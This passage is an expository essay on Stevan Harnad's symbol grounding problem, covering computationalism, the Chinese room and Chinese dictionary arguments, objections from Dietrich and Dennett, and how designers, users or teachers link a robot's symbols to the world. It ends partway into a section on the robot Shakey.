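# Symbol grounding: Harnad's argument that an artificial agent's symbols must not depend on an outside interpreter

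## What a symbol system is, and where its meaning comes from

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the symbols inside a system, such as a computer or a brain, can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who build it or read its output. It belongs to cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1987 and wrote the standard statement of it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He held that a model of a mind must connect its symbols to the world through its own capacities, and he called this connection grounding. A connection that depends on an outside interpreter does not count as grounding. An outside interpreter is any mind other than the system's own that links the system's symbols to what they stand for.

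Harnad aimed the argument at one theory of the mind, which had dominated cognitive science since the 1960s.

### The mind as a symbol system

Computationalism, in the strict form that Harnad attacked, is the view that thinking is nothing but running the right symbol system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that its defenders believed the mind is literally a computing system, and that the same computation could run on silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers.

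The view spread partly because the alternative, behaviourism, had stopped producing new ideas. For decades behaviourism had confined psychology to stimuli, responses, and the rewards and punishments that shape them. In *Cohabitation*, Harnad recalls how his teacher D. O. Hebb showed undergraduates what this left out. Hebb would present two digits, say 7 and 2, pause, and then point out how different the response would be if someone had earlier said "subtract" or "add". The earlier word must leave something in the student's head that acts on the digits when they appear. Harnad grants that the example does not refute behaviourism, but anyone who has seen a computer program can easily see that a stored instruction could play this role.

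The computer also had philosophical appeal. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) lists three old puzzles that it seemed to dissolve: how a mind can move a body without breaking the laws of physics, how meanings can guide thought without a little person in the head who understands them (and whose own thinking would then need explaining), and how anyone could test a hypothesis about thoughts that nobody can observe. A chess-playing machine raises none of these puzzles. Its decisions change what appears on a screen, its rules operate with nobody inside to apply them, and there is a definite answer as to which reasoning it went through.

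The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the boldest version of the claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They proposed that a physical symbol system has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be one. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and compared it with the germ theory of disease. Some of their evidence came from programs that did things people need intelligence to do. Chess programs, for example, had gone from legal play to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. Other evidence came from programs that modelled human problem-solving, some of them built from records of people thinking aloud. They added that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell noted that his notion of a symbol came from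 within the theory, and that its covering the symbols people use every day was a further hypothesis.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, with a finite stock of words that combine into sentences. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and why there seems to be no limit to the number of new thoughts a person could have. Fodor called the theory "the only game in town", and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn was among its chief defenders.

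### Eight requirements

Harnad needed a stricter definition of "symbol" than the everyday one, which covers almost anything. He put it together from the work of Newell, Fodor, Pylyshyn and the founders of the theory of computation. A toy system, small enough to work through by hand, makes his definition easier to follow.

Write a row of X's and O's on a sheet of paper. Beside it lay a card with two rules:

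- Where two X's stand side by side, replace the pair with one O.
- Where an O stands beside another token, rub out that O.

Apply the rules in any order until neither applies. Every move shortens the row by one, and the run always ends with a single token. Harnad's eight requirements, in plain words, are these:

1. There are physical tokens, and their shapes are arbitrary. X's and O's would do no better than coins and pebbles, or two voltages in a circuit.
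2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens. Here they are on the card.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens. The card carries marks on paper, just as the sheet does.
4. The rules work on shape alone. Whoever applies them must be able to tell an X from an O and needs to know nothing else. This is what "purely syntactic" means.
5. The work consists of combining and recombining tokens as the rules allow.
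6. Some tokens are atomic, with no parts that matter: a single X, a single O.
7. Others are composite strings, such as X X O X.
8. The whole system is semantically interpretable: someone can systematically assign meanings to it. This covers the atoms, the strings, the rules, and every possible move as well as the moves actually made.

The arbitrariness in the first requirement extends beyond the choice of material. Haugeland describes a game in which a player moves thirty-three lettered and numbered dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. The game looks nothing like peg solitaire, but every position and legal move in one has a counterpart in the other. He says that chess, logic and algebra are equally meaningless when considered purely as formal systems.

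Harnad records an objection from Paul Kube that the definition's second and third requirements may be too strong, because they would exclude some Turing machines (the idealised computers on which the theory of computation rests) and may lead to a regress, since a written rule seems to need a further rule for applying it. The eighth requirement is also less simple than it looks, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Digital Computers as Red Herrings*.

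Harnad nevertheless wanted all eight properties, because without them nearly everything would count as a symbol system. His example is a thermostat. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees and turn it off above 70", and the description predicts what the thermostat does. But the thermostat contains no representation of that rule. In an old-fashioned one, a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Harnad borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one, and the thermostat does only the second.

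Someone can take apart the rules on the card and build new ones from the pieces, for instance by exchanging every X for an O. The metal strip can't be recombined this way because no part of it corresponds to "below" or "off". Harnad treats being symbolic as a property of a whole system, so an isolated piece of behaviour is not symbolic even if a rule describes it neatly. He is similarly cautious about purpose and consciousness. In his view, a behaviour is not purposeful just because an observer can describe it that way, although he notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued otherwise.

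### One run, two readings

Suppose the row starts as X X O X. The first column below shows a complete run, and the other two columns give two ways of reading it.

| On the paper | Read as sums | Read as a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| X X O X | odd + odd + even + odd | press, press, leave, press |
| O O X | even + even + odd | leave, leave, press |
| O X | even + odd | leave, press |
| X | odd | press |

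In the middle column, X stands for any odd number, O stands for any even number, and placing symbols side by side means adding them. Every line has an odd total, and the run correctly shows that three odd numbers and an even one add up to an odd number. In the right-hand column, X stands for pressing a switch that toggles a lamp on or off, and O stands for leaving the switch alone. Every line has the same effect on the lamp, and the run shows that three presses have the same effect as one.

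Both readings fit every token, every string and both rules. If the person with the pencil switched from one reading to the other halfway through, or had no reading in mind at all, they would still rub out the same O at the same point and finish with the same X. The meanings don't affect any step, because the rules don't refer to them.

Not every reading works. If X stands for even and O for odd, the first rule makes the sum of two even numbers odd, which is false. The Open University's *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems* gives a larger example from Haugeland, in which fourteen letters stand for the ten digits and four signs of arithmetic. There are over 87 billion ways to match them up. Under the right one, the string "aka" followed by "ce" becomes 7 + 7 and 14; under another it becomes 0 + 0 and 24. In *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (1994), Harnad used this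 constraint to argue that not everything is a computer, because not everything has a systematic interpretation. The shapes and rules therefore exclude most readings, but in the toy system they still leave at least two, and nothing on the sheet or the card favours the reading about sums over the one about switches.

### Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

The two right-hand columns of the table are interpretations. An interpretation is a systematic assignment of meanings to the tokens of a symbol system. The key to a map, for example, assigns rivers to blue lines and churches to crosses. The referent of a symbol is the thing, kind or event in the world that it stands for. The referent of a particular blue line on a map of London is the Thames, and the referent of the X in the light-switch reading is the press of a switch.

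The meaning of a book is derived, because the ink means something only if writers and readers give it a meaning. If everyone who could read the language died, the ink would mean nothing to anyone. A map's meaning is also derived, even though its shapes are not arbitrary and the line bends where the river bends. Harnad discusses a parallel case, the image in a camera. He says the resemblance between image and object is a physical fact that needs no reader, but the image does not mean the object until someone takes it that way.

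By contrast, when someone thinks of the Thames, their thought seems to be about the river without anyone having to interpret it. This is intrinsic meaning, the meaning a state has for the system that is in it, whether or not anyone else interprets it. Harnad takes it as a plain fact that human thoughts have intrinsic meaning, and his argument needs that premise.

A computer's symbols, like a book's, seem to get their meaning from the people who interpret them. The Open University describes a weather program that stores a number at memory location F734CD61. The program's builders and users take that number to be the air pressure at a certain spot on the Earth's surface, but the machine just processes it as a token to overwrite when the program reaches the right step.

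Computationalists had already considered how symbols relate to objects. Newell and Simon called this relation designation. In their definition, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. That is a demanding standard, and a machine that met it for rivers and churches would be very different from a printed page. But the model of designation they pointed to was list processing, a programming technique in which a symbol holds the address of another list and so gives access only to more symbols. Newell and Simon recall that colleagues asked where the data were and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures.

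### Neural networks in 1990

By the time Harnad wrote, computationalism had a rival based on neural networks. A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation. A receiving unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and computes its own activation from the total. The network learns through small changes to the weights that bring its output closer to what the trainer wants. An early version of this approach lost ground to symbolic AI around 1969. It returned in strength in 1986 under the name connectionism, and its supporters offered it as a general theory of the mind.

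Harnad held that such networks were not symbol systems, because they failed the seventh and eighth requirements. An observer may be able to interpret one pattern of activity in a network. But the patterns are not built from parts that can be recombined under a formal syntax, as JOHN, LOVES and MARY can in Fodor's inner language, so the whole has no systematic interpretation. He took this argument from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that a network either lacks this systematic structure or merely implements a symbol system at a lower level. Others replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that networks can be systematic without implementing a symbol system, and the dispute has never really been settled.

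Fodor and Pylyshyn considered neural networks' lack of structure a defect. Harnad thought it was also an advantage, because a network that isn't meant to be a symbol system has no grounding problem. His own proposal uses networks to connect names to sensory input. In his view, neither approach had progressed much beyond toy tasks, though symbolic programs were better at logic and language, while networks were better at perception, movement and learning.

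Harnad saw that his classification has a weak point, because an ordinary computer can simulate a neural network by manipulating symbols. He answered that a computer can also simulate silicon, but that doesn't make the properties of silicon properties of computation. He conceded, though, that if simulated networks can do everything real ones can, connectionism may be just a special family of symbolic programs. McDermott pursued this objection, arguing that networks are one kind of computational system among many, and that whatever gives meaning to their states will work for most of the others. The disagreement matters more now because ChatGPT and its successors are neural networks that run on digital computers.

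The classification of the symbol systems of 1990 was not in doubt. Harnad asked the people who took them as models of the mind how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than come from the people who interpret it.

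## The argument for removing the interpreter, premise by premise

Harnad gave his argument in pieces, some in the 1990 paper and some in two later ones, *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993) and *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (1995). Put in order, the pieces make four premises and two conclusions:

1. A pure symbol system manipulates its tokens by their shapes alone.
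2. Only an interpretation ties those tokens to referents, and an outside interpreter has to supply it.
3. If the interpreter's mind were also nothing but a symbol system, its tokens would need a further interpreter, who would need another, and so on without end.
4. People's thoughts mean what they mean whether or not anyone interprets them.
5. So a mind is not just a symbol system.
6. So a model of a mind cannot leave the connection between its symbols and their referents to an outside interpreter.

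The weather program described earlier can start the regress in premise 3. Its stored number is about air pressure because a meteorologist interprets it that way. Suppose computationalism is true of her, so that her thought of air pressure is a token that her brain processes by shape. If that token is about air pressure for the same reason as the number is, someone must be interpreting her, and someone else must be interpreting that person. However long the series gets, every token in it still needs an interpreter. Two people interpreting each other wouldn't help, because each person's tokens would need the other's to have meaning already.

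The argument can show that human thought is not just a symbol system without using the regress. That conclusion follows from the premises that a symbol system's tokens need an outside interpreter (premise 2) and that human thoughts don't (premise 4). Harnad himself called the regress a symptom of the trouble. It is useful against someone who rejects premise 4 and holds that human thoughts borrow their meaning too, because that person has to explain where the borrowing stops.

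The step from 5 to 6 depends on what "model" means. In 1995 Harnad wrote that if a system is meant to model what goes on in the interpreter's own head, the connection can't "depend on the mediation of an external interpreter". A theory of mind has to explain the interpreter, so it can't rely on her as part of the explanation. In 1993 he said slightly more mildly that the connection must not depend *exclusively* on an outside interpretation. Other people may therefore interpret a system's symbols, as people constantly interpret each other's words, as long as the connection doesn't require it.

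### The Chinese room

The best-known case for premise 2 comes from a paper that predates Harnad's, the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle's example was the story programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, because they contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories.

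Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked in this way. He imagines being locked in a room and given three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He also gets rules in English for matching characters in one batch to characters in another, and for handing back certain characters in response to the third batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

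The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, and anyone who sees only his answers would judge them as good as the Chinese ones. But he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese. The computer does nothing with the Chinese that he doesn't do, so he concludes that the computer understands none of it either.

Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a chess program that Alan Turing wrote for a person to carry out by hand, without needing to know how to play chess. It also describes a 1961 Soviet short story in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

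Harnad thought his problem was the same as Searle's. The symbols in Searle's Chinese room have a systematic interpretation, and the people outside the room know it. But that interpretation is "parasitic" on what the symbols mean to those people, just as a book's meaning depends on what its words mean to readers.

Harnad also explained why a report from inside the room should count as evidence about a computer. Normally the only way to be sure whether something has a mind is to be that thing. But computationalists hold that anything running the right program has the same mental states, so Searle can run the program himself and report what he finds. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (1990), Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope" because it gives a view past the usual barrier to knowing other minds. It works only against the claim that the program alone is enough for a mind, so it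 doesn't work against a robot whose mental states also depend on its sensors.

One of the many objections Searle heard came from Berkeley and became known as the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

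Some defenders replied that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". The only reason he saw to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. Harnad thought that memorising meaningless symbols could cause no mental state except "intense boredom, perhaps a headache".

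Searle answers that if he doesn't understand Chinese then the system can't, since it is just a part of him. This step is weak because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, though the person doesn't. In a thought experiment that Cole published in 1984, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of a person's neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons' ignorance of English would not show that the person they make up doesn't understand English. Similarly, someone who carries out the steps of a process may not be a reliable judge of what it produces. The Chinese room therefore shows that a person can run the program without understanding Chinese, but it takes a further argument to show that nothing else there understands it.

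Harnad's premise does not need that further argument, because it concerns what connects a squiggle to hamburgers, not who understands. A defender of the systems reply has to find that connection somewhere in the system, but the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters supply only more tokens and more rules about tokens. Harnad's own illustration presents this problem without the man in the room.

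### The Chinese dictionary

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each word the learner looks up is defined by more characters, which have their own entries. Harnad's example is the entry for "zebra", which gives the characters for "horse" and "striped". Someone who reads the entry in English translation understands it at once, but the learner just has two more words to look up. The learner stays on what Harnad calls a merry-go-round, without finding out what any of the words mean.

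Harnad thought this version of the task difficult but perhaps not impossible, because cryptologists do something similar when they decipher ancient languages and secret codes. But cryptologists use more than the symbols, since they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. They count how often words occur and guess what an ancient culture or an enemy government is likely to have written about. They then translate the text into a language they already understand.

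In the other version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. There is no earlier language to translate into, and no knowledge of the world to guide a guess. Harnad thought this impossible, and held that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces much the same task. (A whole literature would help no more than the dictionary, he added in a note.)

A follower of Fodor might object that people do have an earlier language, the inner language of thought. Harnad replied in 1995 that, according to computationalism, this inner language is itself a symbol system. Its words are therefore ungrounded tokens too, and make sense only to someone who already knows what at least some of them mean. Having the inner language doesn't help the learner understand what the words of either language are about.

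The illustration is persuasive, but the impossibility comes partly from Harnad's stipulation that the learner has only words, whereas a real child also has eyes and hands. He is entitled to stipulate this, because a pure symbol system has no eyes or hands either. A running program differs from a dictionary in that it does things, but that matters less than it might seem, because a pure symbol system only turns some tokens into others, and the learner using the dictionary already does that.

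### One reading or many

Cryptologists can work from word frequencies because the pattern of symbols in a text rules out most readings. A large enough dictionary might rule out all but one. The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater took the possibility of multiple readings to be the grounding problem itself. Harnad quotes their definition of the problem as the possibility that an outsider could impose an arbitrary new interpretation on the system's basic symbols. If they were right, adding structure until only one interpretation was left would solve the problem.

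Harnad replied that the number of possible interpretations was the wrong problem. A symbol system with only one possible interpretation, even provably only one, would still be ungrounded, because the interpretation comes from the mind of whoever interprets the system.

The row of X's and O's from the previous section had two readings, one about sums and one about a light switch. Suppose someone adds tokens and rules until only the sums fit. The person with the pencil can still follow the steps without having heard of numbers. The marks can now stand for only one thing, but a reader still has to make them stand for it. An inscription that nobody can read is in the same position if it has only one correct decipherment.

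If a system has several equally good readings, its tokens and rules can't have settled which is right, and something else has to. But having only one good reading doesn't show that the reading belongs to the system. The difference between having a single reading and having an intrinsic one matters again in Dennett's case below, because he argues from the existence of rival interpretations that no meaning is intrinsic.

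### The hall of mirrors

Hermeneutics is the interpretation of texts, and Harnad coined the phrase "hermeneutic hall of mirrors" for the mistake of justifying an interpretation with more interpretation. For example, someone sees a message in tea leaves. When a sceptic asks for a justification, the tea-leaf reader looks at the cup again and finds more of the message. The new part agrees with the old part because the same person read both in the same way.

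The mistake is harder to notice with a symbol system. Tea-leaves may stop fitting the story someone reads into them, but a symbol system has a systematic interpretation by definition. Once a person starts to read a program's output as a conversation in Chinese, later outputs will keep fitting that reading. They fit because the system is interpretable, which nobody had disputed, so the fit is not evidence that the program means what it prints, even though the evidence seems to grow with each output.

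Harnad thought AI researchers did this all the time. He was replying to one of them, Michael Dyer, who had described a simulated system called COUNT. People could interpret COUNT as understanding arithmetic, and its parts as "knowledge", "concepts" and "episodic memory". Harnad objected that all these interpretations came from the same interpreter, so none could support the others. An abacus doesn't understand numbers either, though people can interpret it as adding them.

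In the 1990 paper, Harnad described how a program can lose the appearance of understanding. For a while it sensibly answers questions about who did what, where and why in a scene. Then it turns out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. People have gaps in their knowledge too, but Harnad thought that mistakes this basic cast doubt on whether the program knew anything at all. A programmer can add the missing fact, but the program will then make another such mistake. Harnad compared adding the fact to taking a few more turns through the dictionary. He saw the same over-interpretation in experiments that tried to teach language to apes. He suggested that perhaps researchers should train both apes and computers in a Chinese code, to avoid reading too much into the results. But he doubted this would work, because the tasks were so simple that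 the researchers would probably crack the code.

The howlers came from the programs of the time, and a system that doesn't make them gives no such grounds for doubt. The point about self-confirming interpretation applies however well a system performs, but it only removes one reason to believe that the system has meanings of its own. It gives no reason to believe that the system lacks them. Harnad granted that even with a teacup, nobody but the teacup could know for certain that it has no mind.

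### What Harnad did not claim

In a note to the 1990 paper, Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for cognitive modelling, not for AI in general. If symbols alone can do everything people want from a machine, such as an automated dictionary, there is no reason to insist that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, because people's symbols have intrinsic meaning and people could do things that computers couldn't. That prediction about engineering could be wrong without weakening his argument. Searle likewise did not object to what he called "weak" AI, the use of computers as tools for testing theories of the mind.

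Harnad used "a model of the mind" to mean something that would have a mind of its own. A psychologist who writes a program to predict how long people take to recognise a word is making a model in an ordinary sense, and can interpret its symbols however she likes. The conclusion in step 6 doesn't apply to her unless she claims that the program really thinks.

Harnad wrote in the 1993 paper that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that nobody can prove it either necessary or sufficient for meaning. It is logically possible for a grounded system to lack intrinsic meanings and for an ungrounded symbol system to have them. He was only betting that a system with all of a person's abilities, including the ability to deal with objects, would have a mind.

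That is hard to reconcile with an argument that seems to prove that symbols alone can't be enough. The abstract of the same paper includes a warning about an infinite regress, and in his reply to Dyer he had called groundedness as necessary to thinking as being airborne is to flying. If an ungrounded symbol system could have intrinsic meanings, then premise 2 is not true of every possible symbol system, and steps 5 and 6 don't follow with certainty.

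Premise 2 is easier to defend as a claim about explanation. A complete description of a symbol system includes every token, rule and possible move, but not what the tokens stand for. If some computer did have meanings of its own, the fact that it manipulates tokens by shape would not explain why. Read this way, the argument shows that computationalism doesn't explain meaning, but leaves open whether a computer can have meanings of its own. This still counts against computationalism, because its defenders offered symbol manipulation as the whole explanation of thinking.

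### Dietrich: meaning for the machine

The philosopher Eric Dietrich thought computers already had meanings that didn't depend on people. Harnad answered him in *Against Computational Hermeneutics* (1990), quoting him at length. Dietrich held that to think is to compute certain functions. His example was a machine that runs Lisp, a programming language much used in AI at the time.

To evaluate an expression that contains a variable, the machine has to look up the variable's value, which is another Lisp expression. Suppose the variable PET has the value (CAT DOG). When the machine reaches PET, it fetches (CAT DOG). Dietrich argued that the machine treats PET as denoting that expression, whatever people take PET to mean. The variable therefore has a meaning for the machine, and what the machine does next depends on that meaning. If he was right, computers do more than manipulate shapes (against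 premise 1), and at least some of their symbols don't need an outside interpreter (against premise 2).

Harnad replied by quoting Dietrich's passage with Searle's nonsense phrase "squiggle-squiggle, squoggle-squoggle" in place of the Lisp variable and expressions. The passage then describes a machine that uses a look-up to treat one meaningless string as another. He thought this removed the temptation to see meaning in the process. The rules apply only to shapes, and a person's ability to interpret the steps doesn't show that the machine uses that interpretation.

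The substitution proves less than Harnad thought. It hides what the symbols are about from the reader, and it would make a transcript of a person's thoughts look just as meaningless. But Dietrich's example has a problem even without the substitution. On his account, PET denotes the expression (CAT DOG), which is a piece of Lisp and not an animal. Newell and Simon's notion of designation ran into the same problem when they illustrated it with lists that point to other lists. Dietrich may well have found a relation that holds inside the machine whether or not anyone interprets it, but that relation doesn't connect the symbols to actual cats.

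Dietrich also argued that nobody can understand a computer without interpreting it. To say which function a machine computes, a theorist has to treat its states as standing for something, such as its input and output numbers. Harnad agreed that people need to interpret programs, just as they need to interpret books. But he distinguished explaining what a program does from explaining what understanding consists in, and remarked that if the two were the same, every algebraist would be a cognitive scientist.

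In other passages that Harnad quotes, Dietrich also gives up premise 4. He accepted that computationalism leaves no room for a special property that makes human thoughts about things, and he assured his readers that he didn't understand his own symbols. Harnad answered the first point with "so much the worse for computationalism", which won't move anyone who has already accepted the consequence. His better reply was that being something is different from being interpretable as that thing. A computer can simulate a furnace, and people can interpret its symbols as heat, but the simulation doesn't warm the room. If simulated heating isn't real heating, we need a reason to believe that simulated thinking is real thinking.

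One answer is that some simulations *are* the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Computationalists believe that thinking is like calculating in this respect, while Harnad believed it is more like heating. The furnace example shows that a simulation can lack the properties of what it simulates, but it doesn't show whether thinking is more like heating or calculating.

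### Dennett: a coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett attacked premise 4 most directly, in a chapter called *Evolution, error, and intentionality*. It grew out of a conversation with Fodor about how a state can represent something wrongly. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor dismissed the example at once. Searle was right about such machines, he said: they have no original meaning, "only derived intentionality". (Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something, and original meaning is what this account has been calling intrinsic meaning.)

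Dennett took up the example anyway, and the fullest version is in *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987). An American soft-drink machine has a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device normally enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. It sometimes rejects good quarters and sometimes enters Q for a disc of the right kind. People call these mistakes only because the designers, owners and users want the machine to detect quarters.

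Then someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, US mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters. The design is different, but a standard vending machine responds to them as it does to quarters. The machine still goes into the same physical state for the same coins, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed or distinguishes it from one built for the Panamanian government.

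Most philosophers accept this about vending machines. Dennett makes the radical claim that it is also true of people. He imagines a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead, which look so much like horses that only trained biologists with special equipment can tell the difference. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle and others hold that there must be a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett denies this, as do W. V. O. Quine, Ruth Millikan, Haugeland and, by Dennett's count, almost everyone in AI.

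In another example, Dennett describes a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. The tribe has only met methane, but when a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call it glug too. If they know no chemistry, nothing in their past behaviour settles whether "glug" meant methane or a wider family of gases that includes both. Dennett holds that there are "no such deeper facts" to settle the meanings of anyone's thoughts.

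The ink on a shopping list has derived meaning. Dennett and Haugeland write that if the shopper leaves the list at home and remembers the items, whatever stores them in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink.

Dennett must then explain where people's thoughts borrow their meaning from. He answers that natural selection designed people as engineers design machines, and that people's meanings derive from what they were designed to do. Since natural selection has no thoughts, it needs no interpreter, and the regress stops. So Dennett can accept most of premise 3. He denies only the assumption that meaning must start with something that already has meaning.

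Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled his surprise at how many philosophers had dismissed or ignored this idea as too radical. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, took it seriously but objected to the comparison between natural selection and a programmer. The comparison works only if selection explains why creatures have the traits they have, a disputed claim in the philosophy of biology. Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain why an animal has a trait, while selection only eliminates animals that lack it. If Sober is right, Dennett loses his account of where human meaning comes from, though he could still maintain that there is no further fact about what "glug" means.

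Harnad's reply to Christiansen and Chater helps here, although he didn't write it with Dennett in mind. Jones and the marsh-dwellers show at most that a thought can fit more than one description, with nothing to settle which is right. It doesn't follow that the thought gets its meaning from an interpreter. The tribe's word may be indeterminate between methane and a wider family of gases and still be about the gas in the marsh, even if no visitor ever interprets it. Harnad wanted to explain how people sort and name things, and was willing to leave aside what those things "really" are.

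Harnad also gives little argument for premise 4 itself. He relies on what each person can tell from their own case, and many people find the premise obvious. But Dennett denies that people have privileged access to what fixes the meanings of their thoughts, so he won't accept a report of how thinking seems as evidence. In his reply to Dyer, Harnad added that asking whether a system has intrinsic meaning is just asking whether it really has a mind. If so, premise 4 comes close to the claim that people have minds. Dennett accepts that claim but doubts that having a mind involves a special, unborrowed kind of meaning.

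### If premise 4 is false

Without premise 4, step 5 no longer follows. If human thoughts also have only derived meaning, the derived meaning of a computer's symbols is no reason to think that minds work differently from computers.

The argument still works against people who accept premise 4, including Fodor, one of its main targets. He agreed that human thoughts have original meaning and that vending machines don't, and he believed that thinking is symbol manipulation. He therefore had to reject premise 2 and find something besides an interpreter that ties symbols to the world. He answered that the symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this left nearly the whole problem unsolved, since finding the right connection is almost the same task as explaining cognition.

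A weaker version of step 6 survives Dennett's objection. Even if the list on paper and the list in memory have the same kind of meaning, they lead a shopper to the milk in different ways. Someone has to read the paper, but the memory guides the shopper without a second reader, and a theory of the mind has to explain how. Harnad similarly described an ideal robot that would go on picking out cats when it produced the symbol CAT, whether or not anyone else interpreted CAT as meaning cat. This claim is about what a system can do by itself, so people can test it without deciding whether any meaning is original.

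The drawback of the weaker version is that very simple devices can satisfy it on a small scale. The coin machine sorts coins with nobody there to interpret its states, in Panama as well as in the United States, though its owner still has to decide which coins it has sorted wrongly.

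## Why a link made by a designer or a user does not ground an agent's symbols

The coin machine in Panama needs nobody to interpret its states, but engineers designed the part that tests the coins, and an owner decides which coins it should accept. Harnad ruled out any connection that depends on an outside interpreter, but it isn't obvious which of these people he meant to exclude. Leaving aside who sets a machine's goals, a person can connect its symbols with the world in at least three ways. A user can read the symbols, a programmer can write the procedure that produces them, or a teacher can choose the examples and labels the machine learns them from. We can compare these by imagining the same robot with each kind of help and asking what remains of the connection when the person leaves.

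### Three ways to connect CAT with cats

The robot is a small wheeled machine in a house with a cat. Its program can combine the token CAT with other tokens into strings such as CAT ON MAT.

In the simplest version, the robot has no camera. Its owner types in what she has noticed around the house, the program applies its rules, and a screen shows CAT ON MAT. She goes to the mat and finds the cat. She has connected the symbols to the cat twice, once when she typed and once when she read the screen. If she goes away, the program can go on turning tokens into other tokens, but nothing it does depends on the cat, so the screen will still show CAT ON MAT after the cat moves to the windowsill.

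The computer scientist David Touretzky thought symbols that outside observers interpret could be good enough. If observers assign meanings to an agent's symbols, he wrote, they will find that its computations produce meaningful results. Harnad agreed that this was a reasonable goal for building useful machines, but not for modeling thinking.

A neural network that replaces the program still depends on the user if she has to type the input. The linguist George Lakoff had praised Regier's network, which dealt with spatial relations, and suggested that it made symbol manipulation unnecessary. Harnad answered that much depended on the network's input. If it received images of scenes, it was connected to those scenes. If it received descriptions of them, its internal states matched only another set of symbols, and someone still had to connect those symbols to the scenes. Similarly, the owner who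 types "cat" has already picked out the cat.

Now suppose that a programmer mounts a camera on the robot and writes a procedure that makes it store the token CAT and roll up to any furry shape of a certain size with pointed ears and a tail. The robot then goes to the mat when the cat is there and to the windowsill when the cat moves, even if the programmer is away and nobody reads the token. But the procedure covers only what the programmer thought of, so the robot will ignore a tailless Manx cat until someone changes the code.

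The owner can instead teach the robot. She shows it several thousand pictures, each labelled as a cat or not a cat, and a learning program adjusts a network until its answers match her labels. Nobody has written down what a cat looks like, and she might not be able to. The network keeps working when she leaves, and it may well recognise the Manx cat if her examples were varied enough. But she still decided which animals share a label. If she had given cats and rabbits the same one, the robot would have learned one symbol for both.

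The connection between a symbol and what it refers to is lost when the user who supplies it leaves, but it remains after a programmer or teacher who built it into the agent has left. Researchers disagree about whether this persistence is enough for grounding.

### Shakey and the big pyramid

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI, a research institute in California, worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), it had a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings, and could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects.

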